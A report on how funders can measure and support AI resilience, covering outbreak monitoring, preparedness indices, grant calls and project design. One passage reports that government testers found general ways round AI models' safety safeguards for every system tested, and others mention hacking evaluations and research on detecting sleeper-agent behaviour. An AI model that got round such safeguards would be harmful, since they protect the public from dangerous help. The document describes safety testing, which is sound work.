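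A fairer measure would start when the virus arrived, but officials rarely know that date. A funder could instead have someone add a harmless genetic marker to sewage and time how long a monitoring laboratory takes to report it. The laboratory would also have to show that it doesn't raise constant false alarms, since one that reported an outbreak every week would detect a real one quickly, but officials would ignore it. Even a fast and accurate laboratory won't help much if nobody has decided how to respond to its reports.

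Some biosecurity projects try to reduce infections directly, for instance by cleaning indoor air, and ordinary winter illnesses are common enough to test them on. If 30% of care home residents catch a respiratory infection each winter, and air cleaning would cut this by a quarter, to 22.5%, a trial would need about 540 residents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. It would need considerably more if it assigned whole homes to each group, because residents of the same home infect each other, but a funder could still have an answer after one or two winters.

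Such a trial would show that air cleaning reduces ordinary infections in care homes. A pandemic virus might be much more contagious or spread in other ways, and people would behave differently in a pandemic. Staff may switch off noisy machines after the researchers leave, so it would be worth going back a year later to see how many are still running.

### Incident response: exercises

For incident response, the closest measure of an outcome is how people perform in an exercise. In a simulated cyberattack on a hospital, observers can time how long someone with the authority to disconnect the main network takes to decide to do it, and see whether staff can reach the ambulance service when email is down. At the next exercise, they can check whether the hospital has fixed the problems they found.

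An improvement may just mean that people have learned the exercise. If a hospital takes six hours to switch to paper records in March and two hours in September, under the same scenario, the staff may remember what to do without being any better at handling a surprise. The right people also tend to be present for an exercise scheduled months ahead, whereas a real attacker may choose a Sunday night. A funder could ask for a new scenario each time and at least one unannounced exercise. It would also help if someone outside the hospital wrote the scenario, since staff who will take part have a reason not to make it too hard.

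Exercises can be useful even when they go badly. A hospital that discovers in a drill that its backup telephone system doesn't work benefits if it then repairs the system. But if the funder makes the next payment depend on a good performance, the hospital has a reason to choose an easy drill.

### A preparedness score meets a pandemic

A funder might prefer a single score for how prepared a country is. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, provided such a score, and COVID-19 tested it within months. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed the index with The Economist Intelligence Unit. They rated 195 countries from 0 to 100, using 140 questions about areas such as detecting outbreaks, responding to them and treating patients. The United States came first with 83.5, more than twice the average of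 40.2.

The Global Health Security Index did poorly in early tests against COVID-19 outcomes. Haider and colleagues compared its scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020 and found a weak correlation of 0.31 in the wrong direction, with more deaths in higher-scoring countries. After they adjusted for other differences between countries, the score did not significantly predict deaths, but age did. Each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with about 10% more deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that most published tests of the index had also found that it failed.

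But countries with high scores tend to be rich, with older populations and better records of causes of death. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) tries to correct for this in 183 countries. It takes each country's estimated excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, and divides them by the number of COVID-19 deaths the country would have had if every age group had died at the American rate. A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as expected from the country's age structure.

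The correlation between the index and excess mortality was slightly positive (0.11) before correcting for age and negative (−0.39) afterwards, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have lower excess mortality. After also adjusting for income, a score five points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, where the world average was 1.79.

This result depends heavily on how one estimates deaths. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, the association disappeared. Some members of the team also worked at NTI, which helps to run the index. The United States still didn't fit the pattern, since it had the highest score but 40 of the 57 high-income countries had a lower mortality ratio.

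The sign changed partly because countries differ in how completely they count deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compared preparedness scores with deaths 300 days after each country's first case. A 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 3% more reported deaths, but with 7% fewer deaths after correcting for missing data and 10% fewer after also correcting for age. Only the last figure came close to statistical significance. A resilience grant could easily run into the same problem. A hospital that buys a better intrusion detection system will probably report more intrusions, and a funder that counts reported intrusions would conclude that the system had made things worse.

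The date of an evaluation can also reverse a funder's conclusion. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with deaths per person in the UK and the major EU countries. Early in the pandemic, the correlation was 0.52. By the end of 2020 it had vanished, and by July 2021 it was −0.55.

The newest test of the index, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association mostly lost its significance once advanced economies were separated from emerging ones. The index may therefore have reflected wealth and stable institutions more than health ministries' preparations. In the 2021 data, early detection was still associated with fewer deaths, as was the category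 covering political stability, infrastructure and other background conditions.

So even a funder that accepts the most favourable of these studies has little reason to treat a higher score as proof of success. Countries that score five points more than their neighbours also differ from them in many other ways, while a grant that pays for a new plan changes only the plan. In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, government effectiveness had one of the strongest correlations with the mortality ratio, at −0.60. Having exercised response plans, which a donor can fund far more easily, had a correlation of only −0.12, and it was not statistically significant. This is a weak test of exercises, because the index relies on public information, which can more easily show that an exercise took place than how people performed in it.

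### Who will decide differently?

Research and policy projects often can't show a fall in infections or intrusions, because they produce advice. In its 2026 call on global health and transformative AI, Coefficient Giving asks applicants to explain who would use their advice. Only part of the call concerns resilience, since it covers ways to benefit from AI as well as preparation for AI's harms to health and incomes. Mousa, the programme officer who wrote the call, says the central questions of global health still apply: who is helped, by how much, at what cost, and compared with what alternative.

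Applicants with research proposals have to explain how the work would lead to real-world benefits. Mousa gives the example of a project that is very likely to inform a specific decision by a specific person or body, where the wrong choice would do significant harm. Coefficient is unlikely to fund even strong research without a clear path to such benefits. But applicants don't have to quantify their impact. Mousa is also more interested in getting people to work on important parts of the problem than in funding research projects specified in advance.

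The funder can roughly calculate what a study is worth. According to the call, AI may speed up drug design much more than clinical trials, so a health ministry might have to decide whether to expand its capacity to run trials. If the ministry has a 50% chance of choosing wrongly, a wrong choice would cost $20 million, and a study would reduce the chance to 40%, then the study is worth 0.1 × $20 million = $2 million. The study is worth nothing to that decision if the ministry will sign the contracts before the study is ready, which an applicant can check by phoning the ministry.

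Most grants under the call will last two years, which is long enough to see whether the ministry made the decision but usually too short to see its effect on health. Coefficient could also ask what the ministry was planning to do before the study began, because officials like to cite research that supports what they had already decided. A mention in a government report may therefore not show that the study changed the decision. Asking whether research informed a decision can also be too narrow a test. A study of how to respond to a new kind of AI incident may be most useful before any agency is responsible for responding, when no official has a decision for it to inform.

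### Model-centric research is hard to measure too

Researchers who study AI models can show funders test scores, but the tests quickly become too easy. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier, weakly defended network in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a test meant to be much harder, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A model solved it the first time AISI used it. Once two models succeed every time, their success rates can't show which is more dangerous, although the cost of a run still can.

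Other testers still have some tests that are hard enough to measure further improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 narrow hacking tasks at least once. On Irregular's harder tests, which use real software and hardware, it solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the most difficult ones. But evaluators have to keep writing new tests, and a funder can't easily compare results from year to year when the tests have changed.

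Better scores may also be weak evidence of safety. AISI tests the safeguards that stop models from helping with dangerous requests. Its testers needed minutes to find a general way round the safeguards of one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and nobody knows how many attacks the improvement prevents. Several hours is not long for a determined attacker, and whoever finds a general method can post it online for others to use.

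Researchers who study AI models can run the same model thousands of times, change one safeguard and run it again, whereas no country can go through the same pandemic twice. Their intermediate results are therefore more reliable than most measures of resilience. But those results don't measure how much the risk of a catastrophe has fallen, so a funder that rejects hospital drills because they lack that measurement would have to reject most research on safeguards too.

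## What happened when funders issued open calls?

Open calls that cover AI resilience have drawn hundreds of applications. AISI and OpenAI have both published figures, and each funded fewer than one application in ten. So plenty of people have ideas and are willing to apply for funding. It is much harder to tell how many of the rejected ideas deserved a grant, partly because AISI had planned the number of awards before anyone applied.

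### Three hundred applications for twenty grants

The best-documented call is AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants. In May 2024, AISI expected to make about 20 exploratory grants and then invite bids for larger ones (*Systemic AI safety fast grants*, 2024). The call opened that October. The first phase was worth £4 million of the £8.5 million total, with the rest to follow in later phases (UK government, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*).

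AISI wanted academics, charities and entrepreneurs to tell it what problems AI was likely to cause for the systems society depends on. It also wanted to build a community of people working on those problems, and hoped to reach "groups we have little awareness of or so far underestimated". It would judge the first phase mainly by whether the projects pointed to promising directions for larger grants and whether the grantees came to share an understanding of the field, and it did not require projects to make systems such as hospitals or power grids measurably safer within the year.

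AISI gave applicants examples of work in 15 areas. Five applied across society, such as insurance markets for AI risks and ways to identify and monitor AI agents. The other ten were sectors, including schools, courts, emergency services and water supply. Applicants could study how a sector was vulnerable, gather missing data, or test a remedy, as long as the work dealt with AI that could plausibly exist within two to five years. AISI wanted innovative, relevant, feasible and actionable proposals.

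A project's leader had to work for a UK-based organisation and could lead only one application, although up to 30% of a grant could go to partners abroad. The budget on the first form only had to be approximate. At that stage AISI was collecting promising ideas, many of which probably still needed work to become well-specified projects.

The call for Systemic AI Safety Grants drew more than 300 applications in six weeks. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding body, helped run the review. In its *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), UKRI asked for volunteers who could each spend about three hours scoring applications in the week after the deadline. More than 150 outside reviewers took part and shortlisted 82 applications, according to AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. A panel of experts then assessed the shortlist, and AISI chose 20 applications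 for grants of up to £200,000.

If each reviewer spent three hours, they spent about 450 hours in total, or an hour and a half per application. If three reviewers assessed each application, each had half an hour to read and score it. That is enough time to spot a weak proposal, but not to find out whether a telecoms company would share its data.

### Wearables, judges and driverless cars

The 20 projects have little in common beyond AI. Researchers at Ulster University studied the use of AI agents in judicial decisions, and a team at Coventry University studied the risks of developing driverless cars with AI-generated data. Researchers at Glasgow and Edinburgh universities looked at what AI-equipped wearable devices might expose about people. The company Newtons Tree worked on overseeing language models in clinics, and the science centre of Britain's workplace safety regulator worked on AI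 in high-hazard environments. Carl Macrae, at the University of Nottingham, set out to develop ways to investigate and learn from AI incidents.

At least four of the 20 projects were mainly about how AI agents themselves behave, including one at King's College London that evaluated how well groups of AI agents cooperate and one at Oxford that explored how AI systems should make hard choices. AISI had a reason to include some of this work, because it treats interactions between agents as a systemic risk. But under the definition of AI resilience given at the start of this report, these projects are closer to model-centric research, so probably not all 20 count as resilience projects. AISI ended up with this mixture even though it had told applicants that work on the models themselves was out of scope.

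None of the titles mentions water, electricity or DNA screening, although AISI had suggested work on all three. For 17 of the 20 projects, the first organisation listed is a university. Without a list of rejected applications, outsiders can't tell whether water companies were rejected or never applied. The difference matters because a funder could help rejected companies write better proposals but would have to seek out those that never applied.

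The terms of the grants suited universities. AISI offered 12 months of funding and allowed extensions only in exceptional circumstances. Grantees had to send quarterly progress updates and report any spending that differed from the agreed plan by more than 5%. A university has an office to handle these requirements, but a hospital may not. A hospital could also easily lose three of the twelve months waiting for permission to use patient data.

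### What the grants produced

The easiest result to find is probably a February 2026 report from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The institute's researchers found that AI had helped spread false claims after the Southport murders, largely because people could earn advertising money from them, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*. The website that first published a false name for the suspect had used a service that advertised AI-written content as a source of passive income.

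The researchers wanted Ofcom, the communications regulator, to look into this during its consultation on fraudulent advertising that summer. They also recommended that the government prepare a crisis plan for AI-driven misinformation, and that chatbots warn users not to rely on them while an incident is unfolding. Sam Stockwell, who spoke to the press about the report, co-led an AISI project on the same subject with two others, so the grant probably paid for at least some of the work, though The Independent didn't report who funded it.

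The report names a decision that Ofcom was about to make, so AISI could ask Ofcom's staff whether the research affected it.

The results of the other 19 projects are harder to trace. The grants ran for only a year from about February 2025, and academics often publish long after a grant ends, so it is too early to conclude that little came of the projects. Each team had to write a report for AISI at the end of its grant. Publishing even a page of each report would help other funders see which projects deserve more money.

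The larger second phase doesn't seem to have happened. A later update to Werner's (2024) blog post, *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*, reported that the government had confirmed one in July 2025, but there seems to have been no official announcement. AISI did open other programmes that year, including the Challenge Fund, for questions about AI security, and a much larger programme on alignment.

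The first phase was worth much less without a second. A team with a one-year seed grant may spend half the year hiring a researcher and getting access to data, and have its first useful findings just as the money runs out. AISI designed the small grants largely to find out which projects deserved large ones. If no large grants followed, other funders would have to identify the best projects and fund them.

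### A larger call for alignment research

AISI opened its larger programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another grant went to economists who design rules and incentives for markets and wanted to apply the same methods to AI systems.

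The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, according to AISI's page *The Alignment Project*. AISI had earlier given £27 million as the total funding available, after OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined the original backers. It was unclear then whether some of that money was for later rounds. AISI had planned to take new applications in summer 2026, but now considers a similar programme that year unlikely.

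| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Who could lead a project | People at UK organisations | Researchers worldwide |
| Time to apply | Six weeks | Six weeks |
| Applications | More than 300 | More than 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82, or about 27% | 101, or about 13% |
| Funded | 20, or about 6.7% | 60, or about 7.5% |
| Share of the shortlist funded | 24% | 59% |
| Largest possible grant | £200,000 | £1 million |
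| Total | Up to £4 million | More than £27 million |

The Alignment Project was open to the whole world and offered grants up to five times as large, so its 800 applications don't necessarily mean that alignment researchers have far more projects ready than people in resilience do. Three hundred applications is a lot for a call limited to projects led by UK organisations, in a field that many applicants may never have heard of by that name.

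The two programmes also treated their shortlists differently. In the systemic programme, shortlisted applicants sent in a detailed budget and more information about their partners, and the panel judged the result. In the Alignment Project, shortlisted applicants first worked with AISI's staff to improve their plan, their budget and their explanation of how the research would reduce risk. Reviewers then assessed the full proposal. This help may be one reason why the Alignment Project funded a much larger share of its shortlist. Helping was a reasonable use of staff time because there was money for more than half of the shortlist. In the systemic programme, three-quarters of that effort would have gone into proposals that AISI turned down.

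### Why success rates reveal so little

The success rates of 6.7% and 7.5% mostly reflect how much money AISI had. It planned about 20 systemic grants before the call opened, and it made 20. The success rate would have been 3.3% with 600 applicants and 20% with 100, even if the best 20 proposals were equally good in both cases.

The Alignment Project shows the same effect. It started with about £15 million, enough to fund 33 projects at the average grant size, or about 4% of applications. Money from new backers raised the success rate to 7.5%, with no change in the applications.

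The 27% shortlisting rate is an imperfect measure too. Reviewers read the applications to choose the 82, but they also had to keep the shortlist manageable for the panel, and it came to about four applications for each grant. AISI had warned applicants that it might shortlist partly at random. Funders who do this usually accept the best applications, reject the worst and draw lots among those in between that reviewers can't rank. If AISI used a lottery, some of the 82 were no better than others that missed out.

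So the shortlist doesn't show that all 82 projects were fundable. The awards are better evidence, because AISI presumably wouldn't have spent £4 million on projects it thought were bad. It found at least 20 projects it was willing to fund, but it's unclear how many of the 62 that didn't get past the last stage were also good enough. If a quarter were, AISI could have funded about 15 more for about £3 million, well within the £4.5 million it had set aside for later phases. If three-quarters were, it would have needed more than £9 million to fund them all.

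AISI could narrow this range by publishing how many of the 82 the panel considered worth funding, regardless of the budget. Other funders would learn far more about how scarce fundable projects are from that number than from the success rate. They still wouldn't know whether those projects were the most important ones, since a panel can only judge what people send in.

### Coefficient Giving's three calls

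Coefficient Giving set no minimum or maximum number of grants for its AI governance call and intended to fund or recommend every proposal that met its standard. Under that rule, few awards would be evidence that good proposals were scarce. But Coefficient's page on the call doesn't give the number of applications or awards, so that evidence isn't public.

The governance call invited work in six areas: technical tools for governance, government policy, AI companies' policies, international agreements, law, and analysis of how the risks might develop. Most of this work is about controlling AI developers, though a few of the suggested projects, such as a database of AI incidents, would also help society respond to harm. Coefficient Giving had hoped to keep the call open indefinitely but closed it in January 2026. It said at the time that it was excited about the applications it had funded, although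 Muehlhauser later complained that no good applications had come in for many critical gaps.

The biosecurity call, which closed on 11 May 2026, is more relevant to resilience. Applicants had to describe their project in at most 500 words, and Coefficient Giving named four priorities:

- stopping a disease from spreading, for example with respirators and air filters
- technical safeguards and rules for dangerous technologies, including screening of DNA orders
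- policy work and advocacy
- bringing more people into the field.

As examples of these priorities, Coefficient suggested testing whether ordinary household textiles could replace the filters in a home-made air cleaner, and developing a very cheap device to measure how many particles get inside a respirator. Both suggestions were specific enough that an engineer who had never heard of Coefficient would know how to start. Others were much less specific, such as work on how to detect and disrupt bioterrorists.

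Coefficient also listed areas it was much less likely to fund, including ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air and genetic sequencing to spot unknown pathogens. The list probably disappointed some applicants but saved them time. Coefficient especially encouraged people who would judge their success by a concrete real-world result, which for the respirator device might be the number of factories or hospitals using it.

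Some of the biosecurity call covered work on AI models, such as testing whether a model can help experts with new and dangerous pathogens. So the total number of applications wouldn't be the number of resilience proposals either, unless Coefficient counted proposals about AI models separately.

The third call, on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, shows how a funder's plans can change the number of awards after people have applied. Coefficient Giving planned to give $8–10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It wanted to fund AI systems that make better forecasts, and tools that check facts or test arguments for people making important decisions. Some of this is research on models, but a tool that helped officials catch false claims during a crisis could count as resilience.

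The deadline was 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals, but expected to fund fewer than planned. Because the wind-down lowered the expected number of awards, a low number would not be evidence that the applications were weak.

After a change like this, a researcher who has spent a week on a proposal, and perhaps persuaded a ministry to test the tool, may also be slower to respond to the next call. Funders need to be able to close programmes that no longer seem worthwhile, but they could promise in advance to spend a minimum amount on any call they open.

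### OpenAI's fourteen policy grants

In August 2026, OpenAI chose 14 projects from more than 400 responses to a call for policy ideas. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. They last six months, and OpenAI expects results in 2027. These grants are separate from the OpenAI Foundation's.

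OpenAI placed nine projects under economic opportunity and five under resilience. Three of the five clearly concern harm from advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself without control, and set out who should tell whom when those signs appear. The Nuclear Threat Initiative will examine whether countries can legally share sensitive information about AI and biological risks, then design a basic way to share it. The Council on Strategic Risks will train national security professionals in AI safety.

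The other two awards are harder to classify as AI resilience. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will use AI agents to simulate how households respond to government payments. Yonsei University in South Korea will test whether AI can help assess how well parliament oversees the government. Both projects could make governments work better, but so could many projects that aren't usually called AI resilience. A funder with a narrower definition would have counted three resilience awards.

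About 3.5% of the responses succeeded, roughly half the rate for AISI's systemic grants. Again, the success rate depends mainly on how much money was available. The average cash grant was about $71,000, which pays for about four months of one person's work at the $200,000 a year assumed earlier.

OpenAI invited applicants to challenge its policy ideas as well as build on them. But some of the people best placed to do so may have stayed away because they didn't want OpenAI's money, so the 400 responses may leave out an unknown share of the field.

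### What a call costs the people who answer it

Applicants who get nothing do most of the work in an open call. If each of the 400 applicants to OpenAI's call spent 20 hours on a proposal, together they would have spent 8,000 hours, or five years of one person's work. At $200,000 a year, OpenAI's $1 million in cash would pay for the same amount of work.

The true figure may be much lower if the applications were short. Some of the work is useful even without a grant, since writing a proposal may help a researcher clarify her plans, and she may send the same text to another funder. But when a call has a small budget and a long form, the time spent applying can easily be worth more than what the field gets back.

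A short first stage saves applicants a lot of time. Coefficient estimated that the first form for its governance call would take an hour and a full proposal six hours. At those rates, if 400 people filled in the form and 40 of them went on to write full proposals, they would spend 640 hours in total, compared with 2,400 hours if all 400 wrote full proposals. But a project is harder to judge from 500 words, and well-known applicants may benefit because reviewers can fill in missing details from what they already know.

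Reviewing proposals also takes a lot of work. Before another AI call, UKRI (2026) described traditional peer review as a considerable burden when many people are likely to apply. It had applicants review one another's proposals instead, which spreads the work and shows applicants what a competitive proposal looks like. Applicants already know the call's aims and criteria, so they need less briefing than outsiders. But they are also competitors and may know little about each other's subjects. UKRI acknowledged that the extra work is hard on junior and part-time researchers, and let other members of their teams do the reviewing.

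Payment terms also affect who can apply. AISI originally paid Challenge Fund grants only after the project ended. A charity with £100,000 in the bank would have struggled to accept a £200,000 grant on those terms, because it would have run out of money halfway through. After more than a hundred applications in three months and some complaints, AISI switched to monthly payments and published clearer guidance on costs. Grantees still had to spend their own money first, but they could claim it back within weeks.

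The funder learned about this problem through its open call, and might never have heard about it if it had approached ten large universities directly. A charity that didn't apply because of the payment terms wouldn't have appeared in the application figures, so a funder could have mistaken its absence for a lack of projects.

### Broad and narrow calls

A broad call makes most sense when the funder doesn't yet know what the problems are. In 2024, AISI knew a great deal about testing models but much less about courts or telecoms networks, so a narrow call would have brought in only ideas its staff had already thought of. Its broad call brought in ideas about both courts and telecoms networks.

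The drawback is that the projects are hard to compare or combine. A panel would struggle to choose between a study of wearable devices and one of driverless cars, for example, because few people understand both. This may be part of the reason AISI needed so many reviewers. Even if all 20 projects succeeded, no sector would be well protected, because most had only one or two small grants.

In a narrow call, a funder can set the same test for everyone. For example, it could ask for household materials that work as air filters, give five teams the same particle counter, and pay for further work on the best design. A few filtration experts could review every proposal. The *AI Safety Fund*, run by the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI companies, has tried something in between, with separate calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, testing AI agents and AI-generated content. According to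 the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, these calls led to 11 grants worth more than $5 million. One recipient, the California Institute of Technology, is working on using AI to detect proteins that imitate known biological threats.

AISI's *Our priority research areas* built the Alignment Project around two broad questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The grantees' fields range from mathematics to economics, but every project is meant to help answer one of those questions, so reviewers can at least ask of each whether it does. The 2025 technical safety call was more specific, giving detailed guidance on 21 research areas.

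Narrow calls can also give better evidence about scarcity than broad ones. If a funder offered water companies enough money to plan how to keep the taps running by hand during a cyberattack, advertised the call well and got only three replies, it would have good reason to think few people were ready to do this work. A broad call about AI and society could get three hundred replies without showing that anyone was ready to do it.

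AISI's original plan sensibly combined the two approaches, with small grants on many subjects first and larger ones on the best of them later. A funder that wanted to complete that plan could start with the 62 proposals that reached AISI's panel and got no money. Funding all of them at the full £200,000 each would cost £12.4 million. Some will be out of date, since the applicants wrote them in 2024, and others may already have funding from elsewhere.

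AISI would now have to write to 62 teams for permission to share their proposals, because it promised not to use applicants' personal information for other purposes without their consent. Coefficient avoided this problem in its governance call by asking applicants whether it could show their proposals to other donors, more than 20 of whom had expressed an interest.

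## Can projects be designed before anyone applies to run them?

Several organisations now design projects first and then look for people to run them. They have shown that they can write plans clear enough to attract money and political interest. There is much less evidence that they can hand a finished plan to someone who wasn't involved in writing it, and hardly any of that evidence concerns AI resilience. In most publicly documented cases, the people who wrote the plan went on to lead the project.

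### Three jobs in one application

The Effective Altruism Forum post on grantmaking described earlier argues for separating the three jobs of an application: diagnosing a problem, designing a project and finding someone to lead it. Funders now have to judge all three from the same few pages. They may reject a weak plan from a capable hospital manager and an excellent plan from someone who has never managed anybody, even though the excellent plan would have made a good project with the hospital manager leading it.

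A rough calculation shows how much separating the three jobs might help. Suppose 1,000 people know a field well, one in five of them is good at each job, and skill at one job is unrelated to skill at the others. Then 200 people would be good at each job, but only eight would be good at all three. The skills probably go together, though. If half of the people who are good at one job are also good at a second, and half of those are good at the third, 50 people could do all three. Separating the jobs would still give the funder four times as many candidates for each job, although the funder would never find anyone who wanted to run some of the plans.

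Designing projects first also makes candidates easier to compare. Once a funder has chosen a plan, it can ask every applicant the same question, such as how they would cope if the budget fell by a third. This is hard when each applicant brings a different project.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who commented on the post doubted that the jobs were so distinct, because grantmakers who judge applications also think about what the field needs, and making grants is a good way to test a strategy. Another grantmaker thought that even a long strategy document couldn't convey everything its author knew, so the author should probably make grants too. This objection is serious because a strategist who hands over a plan for protecting hospitals and moves on may never learn that the hospitals ignored it, and may repeat the mistake in the next plan.

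### From a short pitch to a plan

The Great Refactor was one of 16 plans in *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection that IFP invited experts to write. In January 2026, IFP opened the collection to anyone with an idea, including people who don't want to run the project themselves.

An author starts with a pitch of 200 to 400 words that explains why a problem matters, why the market won't solve it fast enough, and what exactly someone should build. IFP tries to reply within a few weeks. If it likes the pitch, it asks for a more detailed outline. If the outline is promising, IFP's staff and outside experts help the author write a plan of under 2,000 words. It should take 8 to 14 weeks to get from an accepted pitch to publication. IFP then introduces the author to funders, officials and possible co-founders, and helps find a lead if the project needs one.

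IFP pays authors $10,000 when it publishes their plan. At the $200,000 a year assumed earlier, this pays for about two and a half weeks of work. That may be enough for an expert who has thought about a problem for years, but it won't pay for three months of visiting water companies to find out what they need. IFP also pays $1,000 to someone who offers only an idea, if the idea is new to IFP and another author turns it into a published plan. People who want to run a project but have no idea of their own can join a talent database.

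One idea in the call shows how much work it takes to turn a pitch into a plan. IFP suggests a non-profit that would collect weak signs of bioterrorism. A DNA supplier may receive an odd order, and an AI company may notice a worrying chat, but neither may have enough evidence to call the police. The non-profit would combine such reports and pass serious cases to the authorities.

This fits into 300 words, but a funder would need to know much more. Suppose the reports concern 100,000 people a year, ten of whom are planning an attack. If the non-profit identified nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would give the authorities the names of about 1,000 innocent people along with the nine. A good plan would explain how to flag fewer innocent people, who could see the reports, and which companies had agreed to send them. Someone who is good at running organisations may not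 know how to answer the first two questions, so it makes sense to have a specialist answer them before looking for a lead.

### What became of the first 16 plans

Nine of the 2025 plans are about speeding up science and seven are about security. Only three clearly count as AI resilience as defined at the outset: The Great Refactor, a plan to give cyber defenders better AI tools, and a plan to detect new pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in samples. Others fit the definition less well. For example, a plan to find hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour in AI models is model-centric research.

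By January 2026, IFP was reporting progress on nine of the 16, in three quite different forms.

| Kind of progress | Examples |
|---|---|
| Government interest | A plan for new research institutions called X-Labs inspired a billion-dollar National Science Foundation programme and a bill in Congress. Legislators' staff were drafting another bill based on a plan to check published research automatically. |
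| New money | Philanthropists announced a fund to buy the technical documents that companies file when they seek approval for a drug. The Great Refactor's author received grants to explore founding a non-profit. |
| Authors' own work | Authors continued to work on pathogen detection, brain mapping, security for AI developers, mathematical tools, data sharing and the checking of research. |

Work by the people who wrote the plans is the weakest evidence that writing them helps. For example, Simon Grimm was scaling up pathogen detection at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, and he might have done the same without writing for IFP.

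Government interest is the most impressive result, but the plans had IFP's support. IFP sent a bound copy of the collection to all 535 offices in Congress. Caleb Watney, who wrote the X-Labs plan, co-founded IFP, so his idea had a think tank behind it from the start. Without that support, an equally good plan by an unknown hospital engineer might have attracted no government interest. The claim that IFP's work "inspired" the National Science Foundation's programme also comes from IFP itself, and the agency may have had other reasons for creating it.

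None of the results IFP listed involved a newcomer taking over someone else's plan. One of the three resilience plans had won funding for exploratory work, another's author was continuing his work, and IFP reported nothing about the third.

### One new plan in eight months

IFP doesn't seem to have said how many pitches the new call received. In September 2026, IFP listed one plan published since the call opened, which is about delivering medicines to the right cells and has seed funding. A November IFP report on the brain's cell types resembles one of the ideas in the call and may be a second plan, but neither is about resilience.

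Eight months is long enough to finish several plans at 8 to 14 weeks each, especially since authors can work at the same time. IFP may have received few good pitches, or its staff may have been too busy to develop more of them. It had also promised to vet plans much more thoroughly than in 2025, and it may have shown some to funders privately. These explanations have different remedies. A donor could solve the problem by paying for editors if IFP had fifty good resilience pitches waiting, but that would achieve little if there were only two.

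### Focused research organisations

The new plan describes a focused research organisation (FRO), a non-profit set up for a limited time, often about five years, to build one thing that many researchers need. This is usually a dataset or tool too big for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. The staff work full-time towards set milestones, as in a start-up.

IFP's *The Deliverome Project* (2026) proposes a map of the human cell-surface proteins that could serve as addresses for medicines. Drug companies hesitate to pay for one because competitors could use it too. Start-up investors want a drug they can sell, and academics get more credit for discoveries than for careful measurement.

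Reliable ways to measure the proteins don't exist yet, so the FRO would spend its first two years developing them, with 12 people and $10 million. It would then spend three years applying them to every healthy tissue and some diseased ones, with more than 20 people and more than $25 million. Each phase would cost roughly $420,000 per person per year, about twice the figure assumed earlier for a professional, presumably because the work needs expensive equipment.

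A resilience funder could copy this division into phases. For example, a project to clean the air in care homes could spend its first year finding a machine that staff will leave running, and only then buy them for 200 homes. If staff switched off every machine they tried, the funder would lose the first year's funding instead of the whole budget.

According to IFP (2026), the FRO's founders are Becca Carlson and Bobby Hollingsworth, who also wrote the plan. Similarly, Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and set up an FRO in 2023 to develop it. Lean is now widely used, which is good evidence that a tool can benefit from having its own organisation. But de Moura had already worked on Lean for a decade, so nobody had to persuade him to care about it.

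A project may not need a new organisation. IFP's newsletter describes an essay by Jordi Cabana, who calls America's national laboratories "the original FROs" and wants them reformed. The laboratories already have buildings, equipment and staff. A hospital network or a water company has similar advantages for a resilience project, and it also has people who will use the result. A planner who always looks for a founder could overlook these existing organisations.

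### DARPA's programme managers

DARPA, the military agency behind TRACTOR, has separated the design of research from the research itself for decades. It employs about 100 programme managers, usually for three to five years. A manager starts by talking to researchers and possible users, then writes a case for a new programme. To get approval, the manager must answer questions made famous by George Heilmeier, who led the agency in the 1970s. They include what the programme is trying to do, how people do it today, who would care if it worked, what it would cost, and which tests would show success along the way.

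Once DARPA's leaders approve the programme, the agency publishes a call for proposals, and universities and companies compete to do the work. The programme manager then follows the selected teams' progress and can stop funding a team that falls behind.

Kathleen Fisher, who now leads the British research agency ARIA and advises IFP on the Launch Sequence, started one such programme in the early 2010s. It aimed to use formal verification to build drone software that hackers couldn't take over. In a 2015 test, professional hackers had six weeks with an unmanned helicopter and access to part of its computer system, but couldn't break into the flight controls.

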